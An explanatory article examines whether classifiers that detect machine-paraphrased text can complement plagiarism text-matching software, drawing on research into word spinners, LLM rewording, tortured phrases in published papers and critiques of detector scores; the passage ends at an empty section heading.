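# Can detecting machine-paraphrased text reliably complement plagiarism software?

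## How plagiarism software works and why rewording defeats it

Plagiarism is the use of another person's words, ideas or work without credit, in a setting where readers can expect original work. Universities, publishers and funding bodies consider it one of the most serious kinds of academic misconduct, and many of them use software to look for it. When a student or teacher uploads an essay to Turnitin, the market leader, the program compares it with a very large database of existing texts. It then produces a report that highlights the shared passages in colour and shows the percentage of matching text at the top.

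Plagiarism software is more accurately called text-matching software, as Foltýnek, Dlabolová and colleagues (2020) explain in *Testing of Support Tools for Plagiarism Detection*. They ran 15 such systems on test documents in eight languages. Some systems helped to find copied text, but the systems also missed plagiarism and sometimes flagged innocent passages. "Software cannot determine plagiarism," they write. A person has to look at how the writer used the source and decide.

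Text matching depends on shared wording, and online paraphrasing tools can reword a copied paragraph. *Detecting Machine-obfuscated Plagiarism* (Foltýnek, Ruas and colleagues, 2020) proposed a paraphrase classifier, a model that estimates, without access to the source, whether a machine has reworded a passage. *Identifying Machine-Paraphrased Plagiarism* (Wahle, Ruas and colleagues, 2022) extended this work to another paraphrasing tool, more kinds of text and newer models. Both research groups, which overlap, want to use the classifier as an extra step alongside text matching. Whether that is a good idea depends first on what matching can and cannot find.

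### Matching sequences of words

Turnitin's database holds current and archived web pages, thousands of periodicals and journals, and papers that other students have submitted. No program can compare an essay word by word with all of that. *Academic Plagiarism Detection* (Foltýnek, Meuschke and Gipp, 2019), a review of 239 papers, describes the usual two-stage solution. The program first narrows the collection to a small set of documents that may share text with the essay (candidate retrieval). It then compares the essay closely with each candidate. It finds short fragments that the two texts share, extends each one as far as the match holds, joins neighbouring fragments separated by small gaps, and drops whatever is too short to matter.

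The fragments are typically overlapping runs of consecutive words. For example, "The cat sat on the old mat" contains three five-word sequences, starting at "the", "cat" and "sat". A program can store these sequences, or numbers computed from them, in an index. Researchers call the stored set a document's fingerprint. Two documents whose fingerprints share entries probably share text.

Commercial providers rarely publish their methods, so the clearest details come from academic work. Sorokina, Gehrke and colleagues, at Cornell University, ran a fully documented algorithm over 284,834 papers from arXiv, an online archive of research in physics, mathematics and neighbouring fields. Their fingerprints record seven-word sequences. Storing every sequence would take too much room, so the algorithm keeps only some of them, including at least one from any six in a row. A run of twelve words contains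 six such sequences, so if two sentences share a twelve-word run, they have at least one index entry in common and the program is certain to find the match. It finds shorter shared runs only by chance.

*The Detection is in the Details*, an undated post on Turnitin's blog, describes a search for strings of three or four words or more and acknowledges that such a search misses paraphrase. It explains that Turnitin relies largely on fingerprints of a document's distinctive word fragments, leaving out very common words. Turnitin claims that this also catches poor paraphrasing. The post gives no sequence lengths or thresholds, so outsiders cannot work out from it how many words a writer can change before the software stops finding a match.

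### What the similarity score measures

The similarity score is the number of words in a document that the software matches to text elsewhere, divided by the document's total words and expressed as a percentage. (Turnitin's guide for students reverses the division, but that would not keep scores between 0 and 100%.) The guide also says that Turnitin "does not check for plagiarism", and according to the company's Turnitin help site, properly cited quotations, bibliographies and common phrases all count as matches.

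Papers share a lot of harmless text. In the Cornell study, the words "this work was supported in part by" turned up in the fingerprints of 12,966 papers, more than 4% of the collection. The researchers had to set aside 429,258 seven-word sequences, each shared by at least four documents by different authors, before the remaining matches were useful. They also wrote rules to screen out co-authors and large collaborations. This left 677 suspicious pairs of papers. They read the first 20 by hand and judged 16 to be clear plagiarism. One of the four false alarms was a pair of articles that quoted the same passage from Einstein. Citron and Ginsparg (2014) later studied all arXiv papers from 1991 to 2012 in *Patterns of Text Reuse in a Scientific Corpus*. They inferred a baseline of reuse that scientists accept in practice, and found it surprisingly permissive by the standards of other settings.

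The score also doesn't show who wrote a passage first. In the student guide's example, Eric gets hold of his classmate Jane's paper and submits it before she does. He scores 25%, while Jane scores 100% because his copy is already in the database. The score depends on the settings too. Users of iThenticate, the Turnitin product that publishers use, can exclude quotations, bibliographies and any match below a chosen number of words, according to Crossref's documentation. The London School of Economics sensibly has a policy that no score threshold should decide whether to investigate a student, according to its guide *How to use and interpret Turnitin similarity reports*.

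A high similarity score is a reason to read the matches, and a low one is even weaker evidence because the text may be original or copied in other words.

### Rewording by hand, by spinner and by language model

Writers reworded their sources long before software did it for them. Teachers use the term patchwriting for copying a passage and making small changes, such as deleting a few words, altering the grammar or, in Rebecca Howard's 1993 definition, "plugging in one-for-one synonym-substitutes" (quoted in full in University of Hawaii's *Patchwriting*). It is common among students, many of whom are honestly trying to paraphrase. Teachers disagree about whether it is plagiarism when the student cites the source.

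Word spinners automate the replacement of words with synonyms. They come from search engine optimisation, which aims to raise websites in search rankings. A promoter would copy a site many times, run each copy through a spinner so that search engines did not recognise it as a duplicate, and link all the copies back to the original. Spinners such as SpinBot and SpinnerChief mostly keep a sentence's word order and replace individual words.

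Wahle and colleagues give an example from a research paper. The original sentence begins "A mathematically rigorous approach to quantum field theory based on operator algebras" and calls this approach algebraic quantum field theory. SpinBot changes the opening to "A numerically thorough way to deal with quantum field hypothesis dependent on administrator algebras" and the name to "arithmetical quantum field hypothesis". A physicist would notice the changed terms, but a program that needs five matching words in a row finds nothing, because the longest run the two sentences share is four words ("algebras is called an").

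Large language models (LLMs), such as those behind today's chatbots, can paraphrase whole sentences. Asked to reword the same sentence, a model might produce: "Algebraic quantum field theory uses operator algebras to treat quantum fields with full mathematical rigour." The technical terms are intact, the sentence now starts where the original ended, and it reads well. The longest shared run is again four words, the name of the theory. Both tools therefore evade the matcher, but the spinner keeps the original sentence structure and inserts odd words that a reader might notice, while the model's wording seems natural.

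In the 2019 review's classification of plagiarism, synonym substitution preserves a source's syntax, while full paraphrase preserves only its meaning. Writing before language models became widely available, the reviewers report a consensus in the literature that the most severe limitation of existing systems is their failure to detect disguised plagiarism.

### A toy calculation

Replacing a small share of a text's words breaks up many of its word sequences. Suppose that a spinner replaces each word with probability p, independently of its neighbours. A five-word sequence survives only if all five words do, which has probability (1 − p)^5. Wahle and colleagues give realistic values for p. SpinnerChief's default setting, which tries to change every fourth word, replaced 12.58% of words on average, and a stronger setting, which tries to change every second word, replaced 19.37%. About 51% of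 five-word sequences would survive at the default setting and 34% at the stronger one.

The similarity score differs from this figure because it counts words, and the surviving sequences overlap. A word counts as matched if it sits in an unbroken run of at least n words, where n is the shortest run the software accepts. Under the same assumptions, the chance of this is (1 − p)^(n+1) + n·p·(1 − p)^n. The table gives both quantities for three run lengths.

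| Shortest run that counts | Sequences intact, p = 12.6% | Sequences intact, p = 19.4% | Words still matched, p = 12.6% | Words still matched, p = 19.4% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 words | 51% | 34% | 77% | 60% |
| 7 words | 39% | 22% | 68% | 48% |
| 12 words | 20% | 8% | 47% | 24% |

A wholly copied text that has been lightly spun should still get a conspicuously high score if the software counts short runs of matching words. If it counts only long runs, or if the user has set it to ignore small matches, half or more of the evidence is lost.

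This is only an illustration, because Turnitin's algorithm is not public and may tolerate a changed word in the middle of a match, as the company's blog suggests, and real spinners do not choose words at random. A tool that replaced exactly every fifth word would leave no five-word sequence intact, even though four fifths of the text would be unchanged, while a tool that bunched its changes together would break far fewer sequences. Still, changing more words clearly makes copied text harder to match, and Wahle and colleagues found that scores fell in both Turnitin and PlagScan, a rival product, as spinners changed more words.

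Rewording hurts detection most in short passages. A long copied document has hundreds of chances to retain a sequence that brings its source into the set of candidates, while a single reworded paragraph may have none. A source that the first stage misses never reaches the closer comparison. The formula does not apply to LLM rewriting, because LLMs do not replace words at a fixed rate. Once word order changes too, little still matches except names, technical terms and stock phrases, and a careful reader would discount those matches anyway.

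### Who supplied the content and who supplied the wording

Students can now also ask a language model to write an essay from nothing, a second problem that is easy to confuse with disguised copying. In *ARB*, a set of test texts for detection programs, Perrone and Romano (2026) separate the origin of the content from the origin of the wording, which gives four cases.

| | Wording as first written | Wording changed by a machine |
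|---|---|---|
| Content from a person | Human text | Human text reworded by a machine |
| Content from a language model | AI text | AI text reworded by a machine |

In classic disguised plagiarism, a student submits text that another person wrote and a machine reworded. Text that an AI generates from scratch usually has no single source for plagiarism software to find.

Perrone and Romano built their collection from 1,800 human texts: news reports, stories and web pages. For each one, four language models each wrote a new text on the same topic, reworded the human text, and reworded their own. Perrone and Romano told the models to keep the meaning and facts of the human texts, add nothing, remove nothing important, and change the wording and sentence structure where possible. A plagiarist would give a similar instruction, but so might an honest writer who wants a clumsy draft to read better,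 and Perrone and Romano present the rewording as ordinary assisted writing. A text's label therefore shows how its wording was produced but not whose ideas it contains.

Two kinds of program work on these cases. An AI-text detector is meant to distinguish a language model's writing from a person's, and its developers usually test it on plain AI and human text. A paraphrase classifier is meant to detect whether a machine has reworded a passage, whoever wrote the original. Results for one may not hold for the other.

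### How to measure a detector

Plagiarism software and detectors of machine-paraphrased text typically give each passage a numerical score and flag it for the user when the score passes a threshold. Researchers then count how often the flags are right.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine-paraphrased | 150 | 50 | 200 |
| Innocent | 40 | 760 | 800 |

Recall is the share of paraphrased passages that the program flags, here 150 of 200, or 75%. The false positive rate is the share of passages that were not paraphrased but are flagged anyway, here 40 of 800, or 5%. Precision is the share of flags that are correct, here 150 of 190, or 79%. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, here 77%. Accuracy is the share of all passages that the program classifies correctly. It classified 150 paraphrased and 760 other passages correctly out of 1,000, so its accuracy is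 91%.

The gap between 77% and 91% comes from the many passages that were not machine-paraphrased, most of which are easy to classify. A program that never flagged anything would score 80% accuracy on this test without detecting any paraphrasing. How far a reader should trust a single flag also depends on the base rate, the share of examined passages that are machine-paraphrased.

The main papers on paraphrase classifiers use another variant of F1. Wahle and colleagues report F1-micro, which pools the two classes before computing precision and recall. A correct "innocent" verdict then counts as a hit just as a correct flag does, and every error counts twice, as a false alarm for one class and a miss for the other. If 910 of 1,000 verdicts are correct, precision, recall and F1 are all 91%. In a test with two classes, where every passage gets one verdict, F1-micro is the same as accuracy. For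 example, Foltýnek, Ruas and colleagues report that 73 people who tried to spot SpinBot's work were right 78.4% of the time on average, and Wahle and colleagues cite the same result as an F1 of 78.4%.

Accuracy does not distinguish missed paraphrases from false accusations. Suppose a test has equal numbers of paraphrased and innocent passages, roughly as most of Wahle and colleagues' test sets do, and a classifier scores 80%. It might catch 60% of the paraphrased passages and flag none of the innocent ones, or it might catch all the paraphrased passages and flag 40% of the innocent ones. A university could perhaps accept a classifier of the first kind, but it could not use one of the second.

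Recall at a 1% false positive rate removes the ambiguity, and Perrone and Romano use it as their main measure because false alarms about human writing can be harmful. The researcher raises the threshold until the program flags only 1% of innocent passages, then measures the share of paraphrased passages it still flags. In the invented test, that means 8 false alarms among the 800 innocent passages. If the program still flags 90 of the 200 paraphrased passages, recall is 45%. Accuracy has fallen only from 91% to 88%, while recall has fallen from 75% to 45%.

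## The case for adding a paraphrase classifier

Each word that a spinner replaces leaves less evidence for text matching but more for a classifier, because the new word is one the original writer did not choose. When Wahle and colleagues switched SpinnerChief from its default setting to the stronger one, Turnitin's average match on Wikipedia passages fell from 74.5% to 50.1%, while the scores of the simpler classifiers rose by 5.56 percentage points on average. If the two tools fail on different texts, running both should find more disguised copying than running either alone.

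The classifier also works without the source, because it examines only the passage itself. Matching software can only point to documents in its database, and no database holds every thesis, book chapter and essay. Wahle and colleagues consider this the classifier's main advantage. They also call machine-paraphrased text a strong indicator of deliberate misconduct, but that is a claim about intent and needs a different kind of evidence.

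Two years earlier, Foltýnek and colleagues had spun ten whole Wikipedia articles with SpinBot and submitted them to Turnitin, which found the right source every time and matched between 49% and 67% of the text. They then made nine documents of about 3,000 words each, mixing spun text with filler from a random text generator. Turnitin marked parts of the spun text in eight of them, though twice it did not name Wikipedia as the source. It missed the spun text in the ninth, which contained a single spun paragraph of 298 words. So a student who spins an entire essay still runs a real risk of being caught by ordinary plagiarism software, and the case for adding a classifier is mainly that it could catch students who spin only a paragraph or two.

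### Training on spun Wikipedia articles

A classifier learns from labelled examples, so Foltýnek and colleagues needed many passages that they knew to be original or spun. They used all 4,012 featured articles in the English Wikipedia, the roughly one in a thousand that senior editors select for quality. These articles cover many topics and have many authors, which makes it hard for a model to learn one writer's style instead of the spinner's. They ran every article through SpinBot, split both versions into paragraphs and discarded any paragraph with fewer than three sentences.

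That left 200,767 paragraphs, 98,282 original and 102,485 spun. Most original paragraphs therefore have a spun version with the same subject and structure, so a model can separate the two groups only by what SpinBot changed. Wahle and colleagues reused this training set and tested their models on paragraphs from other Wikipedia articles, 944 arXiv papers, and 50 theses by students at Mendel University in Brno who were still learning English.

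The simpler method starts from word vectors. A word vector is a list of numbers, 300 in most of these experiments, computed from the words that appear near a given word in a very large collection of text. Words that appear in similar contexts get similar vectors, so "cat" is close to "dog" and far from "parliament". The researchers downloaded ready-made vectors, such as the word2vec set that Google computed from news articles, and averaged the vectors of all the words in a paragraph. The result is a single list of the same length however long the paragraph is.

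If a spinner replaces k of the N words in a paragraph, the paragraph's average word vector moves by (k/N) × d, where d is the average difference between the vector of a new word and the vector of the word it replaced. The shift is proportional to the share of words replaced, which fits the finding that heavier spinning is easier to detect. If the substitutions had no common tendency, the individual differences would mostly cancel out, leaving d close to zero. The method therefore depends on regularities in SpinBot's substitutions, such as frequent use of formal or unusual synonyms, that move the average in a similar direction each time.

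A support vector machine (SVM) uses the averages to classify paragraphs as original or spun. It treats each training paragraph as a point in 300-dimensional space and places a boundary between the original and spun points, keeping the margin on either side as wide as it can. With suitable settings, the boundary can curve. The SVM then classifies a new paragraph by which side of the boundary it falls on.

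Foltýnek and colleagues found that word2vec with an SVM correctly classified 82.3% of Wikipedia paragraphs. They chose word2vec for their free web application because it offered the best balance of accuracy, speed and memory, although another set of vectors scored slightly higher, at 83.4%. In 2022 the best of the simple combinations, an SVM with GloVe vectors, reached 89.6% on what Wahle and colleagues describe as the same test set. The same pairing had scored 79.1% in 2020. The ten-point difference presumably comes from the settings, which is a reason for some caution about small gaps between methods.

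Averaging word vectors discards word order, so "the dog bit the man" and "the man bit the dog" have the same average. A transformer, the kind of neural network behind today's language models, keeps the order. It also starts with one vector for each word or piece of a word, but it recomputes each vector many times, mixing in information from the other words in the passage. By the end, the vector for "administrator" in "administrator algebras" differs from the one in a sentence about an office. Developers train such models in advance on huge amounts of text, for example by having them predict hidden words, so a transformer has already learned a good deal about which words go together.

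Wahle and colleagues turned eight of these models into paraphrase classifiers by adding one output layer to each. Each model produces a vector representing the whole passage. The new layer multiplies this vector by a set of weights, initially random, and yields a probability that the passage is paraphrased. During training, the program computes a loss of −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the correct answer. The loss is 0.01 when p is 99% and 4.6 when p is 1%. After each batch of paragraphs, the program adjusts the weights to reduce the loss.

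The researchers trained the models for only one pass through the training set to avoid overfitting, where a model learns accidents of the training examples instead of the general pattern. They also limited passages to 512 tokens (words or word pieces), which was enough for 99.35% of their texts. Longformer performed best overall. It compares most words only with their neighbours and a few with the whole passage, which saves computation on long texts.

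### Words out of place

These models may be detecting odd word choices. Foltýnek and colleagues concluded that paraphrasing tools often introduce rare words and words that do not fit their context, and teachers had already reported using unusual words to spot spun essays by hand. But a high score does not show which clues a model used, and some may be trivial. For instance, people who took a quiz on SpinnerChief's output noticed that some acronyms had lost their capital letters, and a classifier could use such errors too.

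Martel, Lentschat and Labbé (2024) test the signal more directly in *Detection of tortured phrases in scientific literature*. They took sentences from Wahle and colleagues' dataset in which a spinner had mangled an established scientific term, such as "flag to clamor" for "signal to noise". They hid one word at a time and used SciBERT, a language model trained on scientific papers, to calculate how likely each word was, given the words around it. After "signal to", for example, "noise" should be very likely and "clamor" very unlikely. They chose the likelihood threshold that best separated the spinner's words from ordinary ones.

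Word by word, the test caught about 80% of the words in mangled terms, but only about a third of the words it flagged belonged to one. When Martel and colleagues instead flagged a whole noun phrase if any of its words was suspect, recall rose to 0.87 and precision to 0.61. The method caught "width and profundity" (for "width and depth") but missed "convoluted neural system" (for "convolutional neural network"). It also flagged "brain tumor", a normal term.

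Their other experiment compared the words inside a phrase with one another using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way and about 0 when they are unrelated. Similarity averaged 0.289 for established terms and 0.136 for mangled ones, but the two groups overlap too much for the measure to determine whether a given phrase is established or mangled.

Out-of-place words are therefore a real but noisy signal, since four in ten flagged phrases were false positives. A paragraph classifier has an easier task because it can combine many weak clues. For example, a dozen odd nouns in eight sentences are hard to explain by chance.

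The choice of baseline matters when a detector adds up clues. Maiti, Panth and Satapathy (2025), in *Semantic Reconstruction of Adversarial Plagiarism*, also used SciBERT to score phrases by the average logarithm of their words' probabilities. They flagged any phrase below −8, which corresponds to a typical word probability of about one in 3,000. They advise against adjusting the threshold to each document's own average, because strange wording is normal in a paper spun throughout and would not stand out.

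### SpinBot text: the classifier, human readers and text matchers

On text from SpinBot, the tool that produced the training examples, Longformer correctly classified 99.38% of the arXiv paragraphs, 99.81% of the thesis paragraphs and 99.87% of the Wikipedia paragraphs. The other seven transformers scored between 94.7% and 99.9% on the three sets, and three of them slightly beat Longformer on the arXiv paragraphs. The best simpler methods, which classified paragraphs by their averaged word vectors, scored between 83.5% and 89.6%.

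Human readers did much worse. For the 2020 quiz, Foltýnek and colleagues took ten Wikipedia excerpts of about 100 words, spun six with SpinBot and left four unchanged. The 73 participants came from the academic integrity community and averaged 78.4%, with individual scores ranging from 40% to 100%. Wahle and colleagues repeated the exercise with SpinnerChief and 32 participants, who averaged 65.6%. One person who got all ten right in the SpinBot quiz had looked hard for oddness and commented, "I never read student works so carefully." Both research teams expect teachers to do worse in practice, when they have no reason to suspect that a text was spun.

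Six of the ten excerpts in each quiz were spun, so a participant who answered "spun" every time would have scored 60%. Readers facing SpinnerChief barely beat that baseline, while readers facing SpinBot clearly did. The comparison with Longformer is also uneven. The model was trained on more than 100,000 samples of SpinBot's output and tested on tens of thousands of paragraphs, while the readers had no training and judged ten excerpts. The result shows that a specialised program beats an unprepared expert on the spinner it was trained on, but not how well a teacher would do after an afternoon's practice with SpinBot's output.

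Wahle's 2025 doctoral thesis, *Language Modeling and Understanding Through Paraphrase Generation and Detection*, nevertheless still uses the same human figure as a benchmark. Its abstract compares newer models that reached 89.6% on Wikipedia plagiarism with a human baseline of 78.4%.

To test the text-matching systems, Wahle and colleagues assembled 160 documents entirely from passages of one to ten sentences copied from Wikipedia, arXiv papers and theses. They submitted the documents to Turnitin and PlagScan both unaltered and after spinning. The table shows the average share of text that each system matched, next to Longformer's accuracy on the separate paragraph tests.

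| Source of the passages | Turnitin, unaltered | Turnitin, after SpinBot | PlagScan, unaltered | PlagScan, after SpinBot | Longformer's accuracy, SpinBot test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 98.7% | 30.2% | 65.0% | 0.5% | 99.87% |
| arXiv | 84.0% | 7.0% | 44.6% | 0.0% | 99.38% |
| Theses | 5.4% | 1.1% | 22.3% | 0.1% | 99.81% |

The last column measures something different from the others. Turnitin's 30.2% is the share of words that it matched. A teacher would probably look more closely at a report showing 30% from one Wikipedia article, but probably not at one showing the 7.0% for arXiv. PlagScan found effectively nothing after SpinBot paraphrasing.

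SpinnerChief reduced matches less. On Wikipedia passages, Turnitin kept about 75% of its original match at the default setting and 51% at the stronger one, roughly what the toy calculation above gives for a matcher that accepts runs of five to seven words. PlagScan kept only 29% and 5%, which suggests that it needs longer runs. SpinBot reduced Turnitin's match more than the stronger SpinnerChief setting did, although Wahle and colleagues report that the two replace a similar share of words. Evidently, the effect depends on how a tool spreads its changes through a sentence as well as on how many it makes.

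The thesis row shows what happens when the source is missing from the database. Turnitin matched only 5.4% of the passages copied word for word, and Wahle and colleagues conclude that it indexes fewer theses than PlagScan does. Such gaps are often the best argument for a tool that needs no source, but a paraphrase classifier would not flag these passages either, because no machine has reworded them. It helps with an unindexed source only if the plagiarist also runs the text through a paraphrasing tool, which many might do, since they can't know what the database contains.

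### What "complement" means

Wahle and colleagues call their classifiers a valuable complement to text-matching software. The claim can be made exact. Take a set of machine-paraphrased passages that someone has plagiarised, and count a passage as found if at least one of the two tools flags it. Then

combined recall = matcher's recall + (1 − matcher's recall) × classifier's recall on what the matcher missed.

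The last term is the one that matters, and it can differ greatly from the classifier's recall on all passages. Suppose there are 200 paraphrased passages, of which the matcher finds 80 (40% recall) and the classifier flags 150 (75% recall). The benefit of adding the classifier then depends on how many of those 150 the matcher missed.

| Passages the classifier flags | Its recall on the 120 the matcher missed | Combined recall |
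|---|---|---|
| All 80 that the matcher found, and 70 that it missed | 58% | 75% |
| 60 that the matcher found, and 90 that it missed | 75% | 85% |
| 30 that the matcher found, and all 120 that it missed | 100% | 100% |

In the top row, the classifier finds everything that the matcher does, and the university gains 35 points of recall from adding it. In the bottom row it gains 60. The same two headline figures, 40% and 75%, are compatible with both. (The formula leaves out false alarms. An extra check can only add to those.)

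Neither the 2020 nor the 2022 paper reports this quantity. Wahle and colleagues tested the classifiers on single paragraphs, including tens of thousands from Wikipedia, and the matchers on 160 documents, each assembled from several passages. They report the average share of text matched but not how many passages a matcher found, so even the matcher's recall is unknown. Measuring the combination would require running both tools on the same spun passages, setting aside those the matcher scores below a chosen threshold, and counting how many of them the classifier flags.

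The missing experiment hardly matters for SpinBot. The arXiv test set contained 41,833 paragraphs, 20,867 of them spun, and Longformer misclassified about 260. In the worst case, all of these errors were spun paragraphs that the matcher had also missed. Even then, if the matcher missed half of the spun paragraphs, the classifier would catch at least 97.5% of those. The experiment matters much more when the classifier is mediocre, as it was on SpinnerChief's text, where Longformer scored between 63% and 78%.

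In that range, much depends on whether the two tools fail on the same passages. Heavy spinning favours combining them, because it hides copied text from the matcher but makes it easier for the classifier to detect. A missing source is neutral, because it affects only the matcher. Short passages weaken the case. Wahle and colleagues found that both kinds of tool do better on longer passages, so a short spun passage is likely to escape both, and Foltýnek and colleagues located the gap in short passages.

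### Tortured phrases

The best evidence that the signal works outside the laboratory comes from published science. Cabanac, Labbé and Magazinov (2021), in *Tortured phrases*, described papers in which strange expressions replaced standard technical terms. They found a few of these expressions by chance, and searching for those led them to more.

| Phrase in the published paper | Standard term |
|---|---|
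| counterfeit consciousness | artificial intelligence |
| profound neural organization | deep neural network |
| flag to clamor | signal to noise |
| irregular timberland | random forest |
| leftover vitality | remaining energy |
| subterranean insect province | ant colony |

Technical terms can reveal paraphrasing software because their meaning belongs to the whole phrase. "Random forest" is the name of a statistical method, so "forest" can't be replaced with a synonym. Cabanac and colleagues thought it improbable that a skilled scientist would invent a new name for a familiar concept, especially while citing papers that use the usual one. *From "Arbitrary Timberland" To "Skyline Charts"* (2025) goes further and denies that such phrases come from writing in a second language. That is plausible for "counterfeit consciousness" but less certain for milder cases, and Foltýnek and colleagues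 had warned that students with limited English often use rare or out-of-context words.

Elsevier's journal *Microprocessors and Microsystems* stood out in the 2021 search. One of its papers, on nursing after heart valve replacement, contained a circuit diagram and a mangled description of a water leak detector taken from a magazine article. The original explained that a sensor "has high impedance when the sponge is dry", but the paper's version was almost impossible to follow. A classifier is supposed to catch this sort of disguised copying, which had got through peer review. The journal had cut its average time from submission to acceptance from 148 days in early 2020 to 42 days in early 2021.

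Cabanac turned the idea into a public website, the Problematic Paper Screener. Every day it searches Dimensions, a database of roughly 130 million scientific articles, for known tortured phrases. It lists an article only if it finds five different phrases or one unmistakable one. According to the Problematic Paper Screener's *‘Tortured Phrases’ Detector* page, this rule keeps only 3% of the articles with at least one match. The rule has to be strict because some of the phrases have innocent uses. For example, "enormous information" can simply mean a lot of information. People then assess the flagged papers and post their findings on PubPeer, a website for comments on published research.

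The screener looks up phrases that people have collected rather than classifying text, so it can find only wording that someone has already noticed, a limitation that Maiti and colleagues criticise. But it relies on the same signal as the classifiers and needs no source text. In a sense it is a simple version of the proposed extra check, with the advantage that an editor can read the suspicious phrase and judge it.

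The number of flagged papers has grown quickly. *Decontamination of the scientific literature* (2022) reported 1,823 in October 2021, and Martel and colleagues reported 11,945 two years later. By early 2025 there were 18,582, according to *Unveiling tortured phrases in Humanities and Social Sciences* (2025). The Problematic Paper Screener's *Retraction Rate of the Tortured Articles*, updated on 21 September 2026, lists 26,346 papers from 50 publishers, and 18 more publishers have a few each. The list of fingerprints used to find these papers grew from 30 in May 2021 to more than 8,000 by early 2026, so the rising total partly reflects better searching of old papers and doesn't measure the trend in misconduct.

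Publishers have retracted 9,327 of those 26,346 papers, or about 35%. The rate varies enormously.

| Publisher | Flagged papers | Retracted | Share retracted |
|---|---|---|---|
| IEEE | 8,815 | 4,050 | 46% |
| Springer Nature | 5,515 | 1,404 | 25% |
| Elsevier | 2,965 | 1,315 | 44% |
| Taylor & Francis | 1,450 | 109 | 8% |
| Wiley | 1,269 | 511 | 40% |
| AIP Publishing | 980 | 12 | 1% |
| Hindawi | 857 | 759 | 89% |

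Hindawi has retracted a much larger share of its flagged papers than AIP Publishing, probably because it has investigated them further, not because they were so much worse. According to the screener, a few publishers also mark retractions on their own sites without updating the central record. The table shows 388 retractions among the 409 flagged papers in *Microprocessors and Microsystems*, the journal that stood out in 2021.

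Retraction can be slow. In *Tortured Phrases as a Sign of Possible Misconduct in Proceedings*, Swart, Fraisier-Vannier and Cabanac examined an IEEE conference held in Ethiopia in January 2024 and found nonsensical text in 260 of its 324 papers, with an average of 11 tortured phrases each. By February 2025 IEEE had attached a formal expression of concern to only 15 of them. IEEE has retracted all 418 of the conference's papers flagged in the September 2026 table, which is more than the 324 papers Swart and colleagues had counted in total.

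The retractions don't independently prove that the phrases correctly flagged these papers, because publishers usually had other evidence. IOP Publishing withdrew 350 papers in 2022 after reports from an anonymous whistleblower and flags from the screener. Its investigation found manipulation of the publication process and of citations, according to *Publisher retracts 350 papers at once* (2022) on Retraction Watch, a news site that follows withdrawn papers. In August 2026 Sage retracted 34 papers from an engineering journal. Retraction Watch's *Sage issues dozens of retractions from two journals it acquired* (2026) lists several reasons, including tortured phrases, suspected third-party involvement and problems with peer review. The phrases mattered more in October 2026, when IOP retracted nearly 100 conference papers that had drawn attention for them. Retraction Watch's *‘Cerebral torment’*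 (2026) reports that one of those papers discussed "savvy lattices" and "shrewd homes" where it meant smart grids and smart homes.

The search itself also makes mistakes. In *Screening Articles for Tortured Phrases With a Regular Expressions–Based Detector*, Clausse, Cabanac and colleagues wrote a second program that looks for the same fingerprints directly in the text of articles, and compared the two on papers from Hindawi. Of the first 200 results they checked by hand, 100 were correct matches in both programs, 48 were false alarms, mostly from indexing and search problems, and 52 were misses. These errors concern whether a phrase is in the paper, which is easier to establish than whether its author copied anything.

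Even so, publishers find the phrases useful enough to screen new manuscripts for them. The Problematic Paper Screener's *Frequently Asked Questions* lists Elsevier, Springer Nature, Wiley and several other publishers as users, along with software companies including Compilatio, a French maker of plagiarism software. Such screening is close to the check for odd rewording that Foltýnek, Wahle and their colleagues proposed adding to text matching, but it uses a list of phrases instead of a trained model.

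The screener cannot show how many spun papers it misses or how well the approach works on newer tools. In 2021 Cabanac and colleagues suspected that advanced language models had produced the tortured phrases. Cabanac later traced them to spinners, and he objected when Sage blamed a language model in a retraction notice for a paper that had appeared months before ChatGPT. Sage corrected the notice in January 2026. Retraction Watch's *Correction to a retraction highlights tortured phrases have been around longer* quotes Cabanac explaining that the team could reproduce tortured phrases with SpinBot but not with LLMs. A plagiarist who switches from a spinner to a chatbot will therefore probably leave no tortured phrases for the screener to find.

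## Two cases against it: rejecting detector scores and finding the source instead

An editor who finds "counterfeit consciousness" in a manuscript can see why a screening program listed it. A paraphrase classifier returns a number, such as a 97% probability that a machine reworded the passage, and the editor cannot see how the classifier arrived at it. Some critics conclude that universities should ignore such numbers. Others want software to keep looking for the source, as text matching does, but to search by meaning, so that rewording no longer hides the source.

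### A score that nobody can check

Debora Weber-Wulff, a computer scientist at HTW Berlin, was already sceptical of ordinary plagiarism software. In *Plagiarism detectors are a crutch, and a problem* (2019), she told academics and editors to stop pretending that it always catches recycled text and to read more carefully. Mind Matters' *AI Is Not a Simple Fix for Plagiarism* (2019) reproduces her main advice, which is to start with the text and look for inconsistencies in its references, then put three to five words from a paragraph into a search engine. If the text still seems wrong, the reader can turn to two or three software systems, but should "read the reports, not take the numbers at face value".

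Text matching is acceptable on those terms because its report points to another document, whereas detectors of AI-generated text identify no source. Weber-Wulff, Anohina-Naumeca and colleagues (2023), in *Testing of detection tools for AI-generated text*, object that such tools give a verdict "without any possibility of verification or evidence", which leaves a student with no possible defence if the case rests only on that verdict. The objection would apply even to a perfect detector, since a test result that is 100% correct still "only provides an answer, but no evidence", according to the European Network for Academic Integrity's *How useful are AI text detection tools*.

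In *Heads we win, tails you lose*, Bassett, Bradshaw and colleagues (2026) argue against any use of detectors in education. Their definition of a detector includes programs that detect paraphrasing, so their argument also applies to the classifiers that Foltýnek, Wahle and their colleagues proposed. They start from the fact that developers measure accuracy by running a detector on texts of known origin and counting the errors. A university that receives an essay does not know its origin, and no outside fact can conclusively settle it. A spam filter also makes mistakes, but anyone can check its decision by opening the message.

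The university could look for corroboration. Bassett and colleagues reply that the usual kinds depend on the score they are supposed to confirm. A teacher who searches a flagged essay for stock phrases is repeating the detector's work, with more bias, because the flag has already told the teacher what to expect. A second detector shares the flaws of the first, and they compare the agreement of several detectors to a consensus among phrenologists. A confession that follows an accusation may come from pressure. This reasoning also counts against the mildest proposal, to use a score only as a reason to look more closely, since the closer look would start from a suspicion. (They are not wholly consistent about this, because they also list detector results among the indicators that may warrant further investigation.)

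The argument is weaker against a paraphrase classifier than against an AI-text detector, because a machine-paraphrased paragraph has an original, while an essay that a model wrote from scratch does not. An examiner who finds the original can confirm the flag without relying on the score. But the main advantage that Wahle and colleagues claimed for the classifier was that it works without the source, and when the source can't be found, the argument applies fully.

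### The 2023 test of detection tools

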